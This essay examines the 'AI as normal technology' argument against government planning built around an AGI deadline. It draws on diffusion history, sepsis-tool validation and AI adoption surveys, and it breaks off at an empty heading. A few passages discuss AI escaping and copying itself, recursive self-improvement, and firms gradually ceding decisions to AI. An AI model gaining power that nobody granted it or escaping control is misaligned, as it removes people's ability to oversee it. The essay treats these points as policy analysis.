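# The "AI as normal technology" critique of government planning for AGI

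## What do "normal technology" and "planning for AGI" mean?

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence, however capable it becomes, will change society over decades, only as fast as people, firms and institutions can reorganise around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in an April 2025 essay of that name for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Their view is also an objection to governments that plan around artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable tasks. If the effects of AI unfold slowly, a law or budget that assumes AGI is imminent is based on a mistake about how technology changes the world.

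Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He and Kapoor were already known for *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about AI products that do not work as advertised, such as software sold as a way to predict who will commit a crime. The title gave them a reputation as AI sceptics that is only partly accurate. Legal scholar Paul Ohm reviewed their work in June 2026 for Jotwell, an online law journal, and found the book "surprisingly bullish" about the language models behind today's chatbots.

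### What the essay claims

Narayanan and Kapoor use "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description is that AI is a tool, and that in areas where errors can do serious harm, its use lags far behind what researchers have built. The prediction is that transformative economic and social effects will take decades, and that people and organisations will still be in control then. This is their median outcome, and they attach no probabilities to it. The prescription is that people should keep AI under their control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. An official could easily accept the description but doubt the prediction, because AI may not remain a tool just because it was one in 2025.

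Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to oppose the habit of treating it as something like a separate species, which may save or destroy humanity according to its own judgment. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not indicate how much AI matters. Readers often misunderstand this. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, took the claim to be that AI is one more in a line of "mainstream and mundane technologies", a reading Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected. Ohm liked the label because it puts the burden of proof on those who say that the coming decades will be unlike any earlier period of technological change.

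The essay has two limits that matter when applying it to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a gap, since defence ministries and intelligence agencies have some of the strongest reasons to care who builds AGI first. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't try to look past the world of advanced AI that they describe. They write that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers.

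### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

Most of the argument depends on four words that people don't usually distinguish in ordinary speech. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) used the history of electricity to explain how a technology comes to affect the economy. The same history can illustrate all four words.

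Invention is the development of new methods, as when physicists worked out the principles of electromagnetism. Innovation turns a method into products that people can use, such as lamps and motors. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a product, as when a factory owner buys a motor. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads and deepens, and it can require changes to firms, habits and laws. For electricity, factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train their workers differently, which took decades.

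In Ohm's AI example, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

Each step also needs its own kind of evidence. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, list benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) for methods and "uplift studies" (trials of whether professionals do better work with a product than without it) for products. They list surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for the later adaptation of society. On this scheme, an official cannot infer imminent economic upheaval from a record benchmark score, because benchmarks are evidence about methods.

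### Two ways to define AGI

The researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg brought the term AGI into use in 2002, as Jasmine Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel wanted to distinguish their goal from "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. Under his loose definition, an AGI should have some understanding and control of itself, solve complex problems in many different settings, and learn to solve problems that it knew nothing about when it was built. In principle, researchers could look for these abilities in a laboratory.

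OpenAI published a very different definition of AGI in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a May 2025 follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that AI which met this definition would be unquestionably important. But the definition describes the state of the world as much as it describes the AI. For example, however capable an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if society does not let it run large experiments on people. Laboratory tests of the model alone therefore cannot show whether it meets the definition.

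The choice of definition matters in practice for governments. If AGI is defined by its abilities, a company could build it without immediately affecting the economy. Officials using the economic definition could confirm that AGI had arrived only after firms had put it to work nearly everywhere, which is too late for a warning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes AGI by the cognitive tasks it could automate, from software development to clinical diagnosis. It leaves open what would happen to jobs, which would depend on adoption rates and regulation as well as on how fast capabilities advance.

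Forecasts have the same ambiguity. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that is decided by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their first essay, forecasters put the chance of parity by 2040 at 95%. The two were unimpressed, because exam performance is very weak evidence of whether AI can replace a professional.

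Narayanan has accepted one version of the claim that AGI is already here. In his July 2026 keynote, he said that existing models could transform the economy without further improvement, though it might take a couple of decades to remove the obstacles to using them. Someone can therefore believe that AGI has arrived without expecting dramatic change soon.

### Four beliefs in one phrase

"Planning for AGI" sounds like a single idea. It can contain at least four:

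1. A near date. AGI will arrive within a few years.
2. A recognisable threshold. There is a point at which AI becomes AGI, and people will know when a developer has reached it.
3. Sudden effects. Once AI passes that point, the economy or the dangers will change quickly.
4. A lasting advantage. Whichever country gets there first will stay ahead.

The prediction that AGI will arrive soon gets most of the public attention, and leaders of AI companies have been its loudest advocates. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these companies also have strong incentives to declare some system AGI, since their valuations may partly depend on the promise of AGI. But an early arrival is the belief Narayanan and Kapoor least need to refute, because they say their argument that AI's effects will be slow would hold even if progress in AI methods sped up arbitrarily.

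They argue at greater length against the idea of a recognisable threshold, contrasting AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. An explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and the atomic bomb affected the war at once. They argue that AGI would be neither as easy to recognise nor as immediate in its effects. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI and the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged" AGI, while other observers saw a marginal improvement. If well-informed people can disagree about whether a model is AGI, then AGI is a poor trigger for policy.

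A threshold could still exist. The policy researcher Helen Toner, who argued in 2026 for retiring the term "AGI", observes that people often use it to predict a phase change, after which everything will be different. She advises them to name the specific milestone they have in mind and explain why it would bring the change. One candidate is the full automation of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could cause some abrupt effects, and they want early-warning systems for it.

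"AI as Normal Technology" is much firmer about sudden effects in general. It argues that new capabilities affect the economy only when they are built into products and those products spread, so there is no reason to expect a jump in capabilities to produce a jump in economic effects.

They doubt that the advantage would last, because the necessary knowledge would be hard for any country to keep to itself. Hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and most of them work for private companies rather than in secret government laboratories. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese developers were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They think competition between great powers depends on which country puts AI to productive use, and they cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding for the historical evidence.

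Different policies depend on different combinations of these beliefs. A "Manhattan Project for AGI" needs a recognisable threshold, because without one its managers could not tell when they had succeeded or how much more to spend. Controls on exporting AI chips to China may gain only a few months, which would matter only if AGI had sudden effects. A near date alone justifies little, because if AGI arrives in 2028 and its effects take until 2050, governments have time to watch and respond.

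### How the position developed

The first essay appeared two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers treated the two works as opposite ends of a scale and looked for a position between them. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published a clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025. They renamed their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay and announced a book for 2027.

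Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Their core thesis is that a long chain of causes runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society, and that both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene along the way. They also separated their economic argument from their safety argument, and a reader can accept either one without the other. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals.

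Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told some of these new admirers that they might have misunderstood the essay. Its thesis had never depended on capabilities ceasing to improve, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough the next day would be evidence for or against it. This position is consistent, but it means that the thesis has to be tested almost entirely by evidence about adoption and its consequences. In a footnote, however, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI developers achieved recursive self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had made this condition part of the main claim, saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" some such discontinuity occurs.

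The latest statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 10 November 2026). Rishi Bommasani, the new co-author, is a Stanford University researcher and the lead author of a report on frontier AI policy for California. The paper announces a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and places the lab's outlook on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously someone takes AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take bottlenecks, meaning the steps outside the AI model, such as testing, regulation and reorganisation, that limit how fast AI has effects.

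They put technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, at the top left, where potential is high and bottlenecks get little regard. They place many AI chief executives there and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slower capability progress as the main way to keep society safe. A government that held all four beliefs about AGI would belong there too. People at the bottom right see the bottlenecks clearly but treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL's own position is at the top right, where both the potential and the bottlenecks are large.

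Kapoor and his colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon. Someone at the bottom right replies only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor's group agrees about the trials but also asks whether regulators could speed up testing, perhaps by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

The model of bottlenecks has hardly changed since 2025, but its emphasis has shifted. Narayanan and Kapoor gave recursive self-improvement only a few lines in the first essay, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on the new organisation's research agenda. The organisation's founders call for "dramatic institutional change", expect AI capabilities "to continue improving quickly" and assume that highly capable models will remain widely available.

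## Why would slow diffusion make an AGI deadline a bad basis for policy?

Suppose a government expects AGI in 2028 and writes its laws and budgets around that year. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would be a mistake even if AGI did arrive in 2028. They make the case across several essays, and it comes down to five steps:

1. AI has its effects, good and bad, mainly when people deploy it rather than when a developer builds it.
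2. Deployment moves at the speed of organisations, regulators and laws.
3. So the date on which a model reaches some level of capability does not tell officials when its effects will arrive.
4. Some costly measures are worthwhile only if large effects follow soon after that date.
5. So a government that adopts those measures because of a forecast date for AGI is making an error.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so a critic has to dispute one of the other three. The claim that effects come from deployment is the least controversial. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many readers find their account of cause and effect almost tautological. A model can't cure patients or replace workers until someone uses it. The main exception is AI that developers use internally to build better AI, which could have large effects before outsiders notice.

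The claim that deployment is slow needs much more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point to several speed limits, and some are firmer than others.

### Safety testing

Where errors can do serious harm, people need to know how a system fails before they rely on it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor drew on a list of about 50 ways organisations predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime or a child will be mistreated. Most organisations used simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because testers struggle to anticipate how a complex model will behave in use.

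*AI as Normal Technology* uses as its main example a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software many American hospitals use for patient records, designed it to warn doctors early. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests. But when outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. One cause was that the model took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so it was partly predicting something a doctor already suspected.

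This is good evidence that testing is hard but much weaker evidence that testing slows adoption, because hospitals installed the tool anyway. Epic released it in 2018, and it reached hundreds of American hospitals. Epic released an improved version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, although nobody had yet published an outside test of it across several health systems. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

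Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) finally reported that test in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. The new version outperformed the old one in all four. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The risk score cutoff needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, depending on the health system, so a hospital could not simply copy another's settings.

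Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that installing a tool is not the same as diffusion, since hospitals were still learning to use this one well eight years after its release. That reply is fair for benefits, but harm can come sooner, because a bad tool can start distracting doctors the day a hospital switches it on. Safety testing slows adoption only where someone insists on it, and the Epic case suggests that hospitals often don't.

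### Unwritten knowledge and experiments on people

An AI system that works in an organisation has to know how that organisation operates, and people rarely write all of this down. Developers therefore have to learn by trying out their products in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. Privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit how much of what they learn they can pool.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two systems that improved through practice. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, but this took more than two decades because engineers could not put unsafe cars on public roads and had to expand testing gradually.

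In an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra raised the possibility that AI might learn most of what it needs outside real-world use. Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagined an AI that practises ten million times on video games and then needs only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to learn a lawyer's job. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended work would count against the speed limit. He also said his assessment would change significantly if, in 2025 or 2026, a general assistant could send emails and book flights and worked well enough that he would want to use it.

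These concessions matter because Narayanan and Kapoor say that their conclusion about slow effects holds however fast AI methods improve. If better methods could teach an AI most of a job before it entered a workplace, one of the speed limits would loosen. The need for unwritten knowledge comes partly from how organisations work and partly from how current AI learns, and technical progress could change the second part.

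The need to experiment on people is a firmer limit. To discover new things about drugs or economic policy, for example, an AI would often need to run experiments on people or institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse to let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly, and they think societies should refuse. A more capable model would not remove this limit by itself, but officials who believed they had two years to win a race could decide to waive the rules on testing. Belief in a deadline could therefore speed up deployment.

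### Factories and electric motors

Reorganisation is the limit with the best historical evidence, most of it from the economist Paul David's 1990 account of factory electrification. The electric light bulb dates from 1879, and Edison's first central power stations from 1881. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, according to an online summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*. The share did not reach half until the 1920s. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that electricity provided 80% of factory power by 1930.

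The delay had to do with how factories were organised. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the old shafts, which changed little. The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on every machine, which let owners arrange the machines to suit the flow of production instead of the position of the shaft. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to 1880–1930 and credits it with raising the output industry got from each unit of labour and capital. Firms also had to learn by experiment how to organise work in the new layout.

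David found that productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major branches of American manufacturing. By then, roughly 40 years had passed since the first power stations.

David's explanation of slow electrification gives a reason for caution in applying the comparison to AI. In a passage reproduced in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he said adoption was slow largely because replacing factory equipment that still worked was unprofitable. A law firm that starts using AI avoids much of that sunk cost, but it may still have to reorganise by changing who checks the work, how it trains junior lawyers and what it charges for.

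Economists have also found it hard to measure how electricity affected individual factories and workers, because the original records of the US manufacturing census were destroyed. Electrification is good evidence that reorganisation takes time, but I would not read the 40 years as a forecast for AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the more recent example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Better equipment exists, but there is no institution able to adopt it.

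### If a company declared that it had built AGI

If these limits hold, an announcement that AGI has arrived should change very little. Narayanan and Kapoor argued this in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They wrote that such an announcement would not be "an actionable event" and would have no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AGI, unlike the Manhattan Project's bomb, would have no unmistakable test of success and no immediate effect. They imagine a successor to OpenAI's o3 model that has the same basic design but always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It could beat every human at chess by downloading a chess engine. This system might well satisfy some definitions of AGI. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained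 it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it would still fail badly at many real tasks. Someone who knew only that the system counted as AGI would therefore know little about its effect on the economy.

Another problem with OpenAI's economic definition of AGI is that the meaning of "most economically valuable work" changes from year to year. Once AI can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value, and people shift to work that AI can't yet do. This argument assumes that there will always be enough other work that people do better, which believers in AGI dispute.

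Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an announcement of AGI is a poor reason to start an emergency programme, especially when the company making it has so much to gain. But their claim that it would have "no implications" is too strong, because an announcement from a leading developer would be a good reason to have evaluators test what the system can do.

Governments can also act on a capability without anyone calling it AGI. In 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. Whether or not the order was wise, officials did not wait for the models to spread through the economy before issuing it.

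### Capability and power

An AI might be dangerous long before it affects economic growth, so Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate reason to think that AGI would not be a turning point for safety. Their reason rests on distinguishing an AI system's capability, which is its own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from its power to change the environment, which depends on what people let it do.

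They apply this to a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's list begins with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing excellent novels, then turns to taking actions on the internet, ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the second group partly describes what an AI is permitted to do. A laboratory could have an AI that designs brilliant experiments and still require a person to approve each order for materials.

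If AI spreads slowly, no level of capability would mark the point at which people lose control. Officials should therefore watch what companies connect AI to and who can stop it, instead of waiting for a model to pass a test.

I find the distinction useful, but less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. People can hand over power gradually because their competitors are doing so. Cotra described a future in which people are chief executives on paper but have to let AI make all the decisions because every rival company does. Narayanan replied that "we're definitely headed for that world", though he expects it to take decades and isn't sure that it is a safety risk. If he is right about the direction, any one company that withholds power from AI may come to face a serious disadvantage.

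An AI could also gain power that nobody meant to give it. Narayanan told Cotra that safety planners should assume every model will be capable of escaping and copying itself. That assumption is prudent, but it means that keeping capability separate from power depends on the security around the model, which someone has to build and maintain.

### Exam scores and forecasts

Officials who want to know how close AGI is will mostly see benchmark scores and forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think both encourage them to expect economic upheaval too soon.

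Benchmarks have a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. But the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at, and much less of what lawyers do all day. The tasks that are easiest to score also tend to matter least. For example, it is easy to test whether an AI can sort legal requests by area of law, because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing would matter far more to the profession, but it is harder to test because reasonable lawyers disagree about what a good filing looks like.

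How useful the sepsis tool looks depends heavily on the choice of measure, even when the data come from real patients. Over a whole hospital visit, the new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But a doctor looking at an alert wants to know whether this patient is about to develop sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted every prediction separately and looked only four hours ahead, 2% to 4% of the warnings were correct. Both results are accurate, but a hospital manager who saw only the first would expect a much more useful tool.

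Forecasts can have the same weakness. Forecasting sites need questions with clear answers, which is why Metaculus tied its "parity" question to exams. A minister who sees the resulting estimate in a briefing may read it as the date when AI will replace professional workers.

Some people who expect AGI much sooner accept part of this criticism. In November 2025, Kapoor and several *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. According to an abstract (Kapoor, 2025), they agreed that AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028, and that high scores do not mean AI can automate real work. Their agreement covers the period before "strong" AGI arrives and leaves open what would happen afterwards.

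One of those authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, has also provided a small test of whether forecasts of AI capabilities can predict when social effects will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the technical predictions in *What 2026 looks like*, which he wrote in 2021, "eerily accurate", but they say that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. He is only one forecaster, but this is the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

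Bad benchmarks can hide progress too. In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They criticised the claim because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they also saw growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help, and they argued that benchmarks are practically useless for measuring such work, partly because it costs too much to repeat. An official who learns that benchmarks are unreliable should become less certain about the future, including less certain that change will be slow.

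### The technical case against AGI by 2027

One can reject an AGI deadline without any theory of diffusion. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and claimed that the survival of the free world was at stake. Two months later, *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an article in the law and national security publication Lawfare, responded that Aschenbrenner had skipped over several technical obstacles.

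Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar situations. At the time, the best model scored 43% on a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%, and GPT-4 correctly answered fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Developers might also run out of good training data by about 2028. Models still made things up, which would ruin the work of an automated researcher that built each result on the last.

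Critics argued that "even delaying the date" of AGI would change what governments should do. Officials who thought they had three years left might feel justified in nationalising AI companies, shutting out foreign researchers or banning some large models. If they had ten more years, they could improve safety techniques and build trust with other countries, and such desperate measures would be unnecessary. The measures might also do harm by stifling the research and cooperation needed to make AI safe.

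Much of the technical evidence is now out of date because newer models score far higher, though Kannegieter never claimed that the obstacles were permanent. A case for patience based on what AI can't do can weaken with each new model. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem because they would give the same advice to a government that was certain of AGI in 2027.

### Is it the date or the suddenness that matters?

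Aschenbrenner's deadline assumed that AGI would arrive soon and that its effects would be sudden. Either assumption could be wrong without the other, and the case against planning around a deadline depends much more on the effects being gradual than on AGI arriving later.

If AGI arrived 15 years later than forecast but then changed everything within months, a government that had prepared for the early date would have acted too soon. It would have wasted money, and any restrictions would have deprived the public of useful products for years. But it would have been right about the kind of danger, and projects that take a decade might be ready on time. In this case, Kannegieter's objection supports slower and more careful preparation, but it does not show that the preparation was pointless.

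The objection is much more damaging if AGI arrives on schedule but its effects take decades, because planning around the date would then be a mistake even though the forecast was right. A crash programme to build AGI first would gain a few months' lead in a contest that lasts a generation. Emergency powers would expire or become permanent long before the effects they were meant to address.

So the argument rests mainly on the claim that deployment is slow, and that has to be true of every use of AI that could cause a national emergency, not just the average use. Cotra made this point in the debate. She said that Narayanan was asking when AI would replace the last worker, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, while she was asking where the first explosive consequences would appear. She thought harmful uses were likely candidates because regulation and customers' preferences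 would not hold them back.

The evidence from hospitals and factories doesn't show that attackers would be slow to use AI, because it concerns organisations with customers, staff and regulators to satisfy. Narayanan and Kapoor have since acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI slowly, and for those cases they rely on a different argument, about defence. Their case against an AGI deadline is therefore much stronger for policy on jobs and economic growth than for policy on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

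The idea that slow effects give governments time to respond also has a problem. Amodei has proposed starting with laws that require AI companies to be transparent, then using what the companies reveal to write stricter rules. He also thinks powerful AI may be one or two years away. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that these positions are hard to reconcile, because governments move slowly and his approach "looks dangerously naive" on his own timeline.

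People who see AI as normal technology avoid the contradiction by rejecting the timeline, but they still face a problem. If institutions are slow to adopt AI, they will also be slow to protect people from it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation already lags behind technology. Work on a protective measure that takes ten years to build has to begin before the harm is visible, so governments have a reason to start early even if no date for AGI is credible.

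Narayanan told Cotra that anyone who wants drastic action should name something observable that would rise before the danger did. Without such an indicator, he said, the argument has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra suggested checking whether staff at AI companies had begun to defer to AI across broad areas of work, including decisions about purchasing and large sums of money. Narayanan said that such deference would substantially change his views, and both supported transparency measures that would let outsiders check for it.

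## Has AI in fact spread slowly?

People have taken up AI quickly but still use it for only a small part of their work, so the answer depends on whether one counts users or hours of use. It also depends on the industry. Computer workers are among the heaviest users, while driverless cars and AI medical diagnosis are spreading at closer to the slow pace Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

### The essay's calculation, updated

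Narayanan and Kapoor based their claim that adoption is slow partly on a single survey. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cited its widely reported finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in August 2024. But most of them used it infrequently, so it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

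The gain is the share of hours multiplied by the increase in how much people get done in those hours, assumed to be 25%. That gives 0.125% at the low end (0.5% × 0.25) and 0.875% at the high end (3.5% × 0.25).

The economists behind that survey still run it every quarter. They question about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online and weight the answers to match the government's labour survey (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI for 6.3% of their working hours, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?* on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. The same calculation now gives a gain of about 1.6 points.

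| Date | Work hours with AI assistance | Productivity gain at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, low estimate | 0.5% | 0.125 points |
| August 2024, high estimate | 3.5% | 0.875 points |
| Late 2024, start of the current series | 4.1% | about 1.0 point |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | about 1.6 points |

The current series starts above the top of the essay's range, so the last two rows are the safest comparison. They suggest that AI has been adding about a third of a percentage point to productivity each year. Output per worker across the US economy grew by 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). If that estimate of AI's contribution is right, AI accounts for roughly a seventh of the growth, which is respectable for a technology less than four years into mass use but far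 from an economic upheaval.

The 25% figure may be too low. The survey also asks people who used AI in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Their answers add up to 2.2% of all work hours, or about 35% of the hours they worked with AI's help. But people may misjudge how long a task would have taken, and an hour saved raises output only if the worker uses it productively. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at American firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

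### How many people and firms use AI?

Few products have reached as many people as quickly as ChatGPT. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

Use at work is also common, though much of it is occasional. In a March 2026 household survey, 55% of American workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Of those users, 24% had used it every day in the past week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. About 39% of all workers had therefore used AI that week, close to the 39.2% in the St. Louis data, but only about 13% had used it daily.

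Daily use may be growing more slowly than occasional use. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that in late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI in the previous week and 10% had used it every workday. The comparison is rough because the two surveys worded their questions differently.

Counts of firms vary much more. The Census Bureau runs the main official survey of American businesses. It has a panel of 1.2 million businesses and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each answers about once every 12 weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share that had used AI in any part of the business in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (official data republished in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The Bureau then replaced "Artificial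 Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its questions because of an executive order. In the reworded survey, the share was 25.0% on 1 November.

Other sources give far higher figures. Among American businesses whose payments go through the financial company Ramp, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisations regularly used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that these figures measure different things. Ramp's data cover only its own customers, and 36% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

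The Census figure has its own bias, because it counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank. About 41% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Around the start of 2026, the official share of firms using AI was 18%, but it rose to 32% when researchers weighted firms by number of employees, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The weighted figure is more useful to an official worried about jobs.

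The share of British businesses using AI doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%, according to a government survey reported in Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). The government commissioned 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April 2026, as described in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026).

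Even firms that have adopted AI tend not to use it much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Bick, Blandin and colleagues call American adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but the share exceeds 70% in only one occupation in six and for no single task.

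However, shallow use could deepen fairly quickly. The same economists found that people who use AI for one task tend to start using it for others, perhaps because the main obstacle is learning how to use it. If so, the hundreds of millions of occasional users are a reason to expect more hours of use later, and the low current figure is a poor predictor of use in 2030.

### Is AI spreading faster than the PC or the internet did?

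Fruits and Stout (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* that generative AI reached nearly 40% of American adults under 65 by late 2024, faster than personal computers or the internet at comparable stages. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed a similar comparison, in which 40% of adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs had reached only 20% within three years.

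"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the comparison between AI and PC adoption ignores how intensively people use each technology and how much it costs to start. Early PC buyers spent a lot of money and presumably meant to use the machine, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. The paper says it is "quite possible" that, on some measures, AI has spread much more slowly than the PC did.

The point about intensity is good, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no figures for the hours people spent at PCs in the 1980s, so they have not shown that AI adoption is slower. The point about cost is weaker. AI is cheap to try because most people already own a device that can run it, which is a real reason for it to spread faster than a technology that needed new equipment in every home and office.

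The right measure depends on the policy. A government worried about teenagers confiding in chatbots should count users, because harm can come from casual use. For productivity and jobs, hours of use are a much better guide, and by that measure AI has not yet spread far.

### Productivity, jobs and wages

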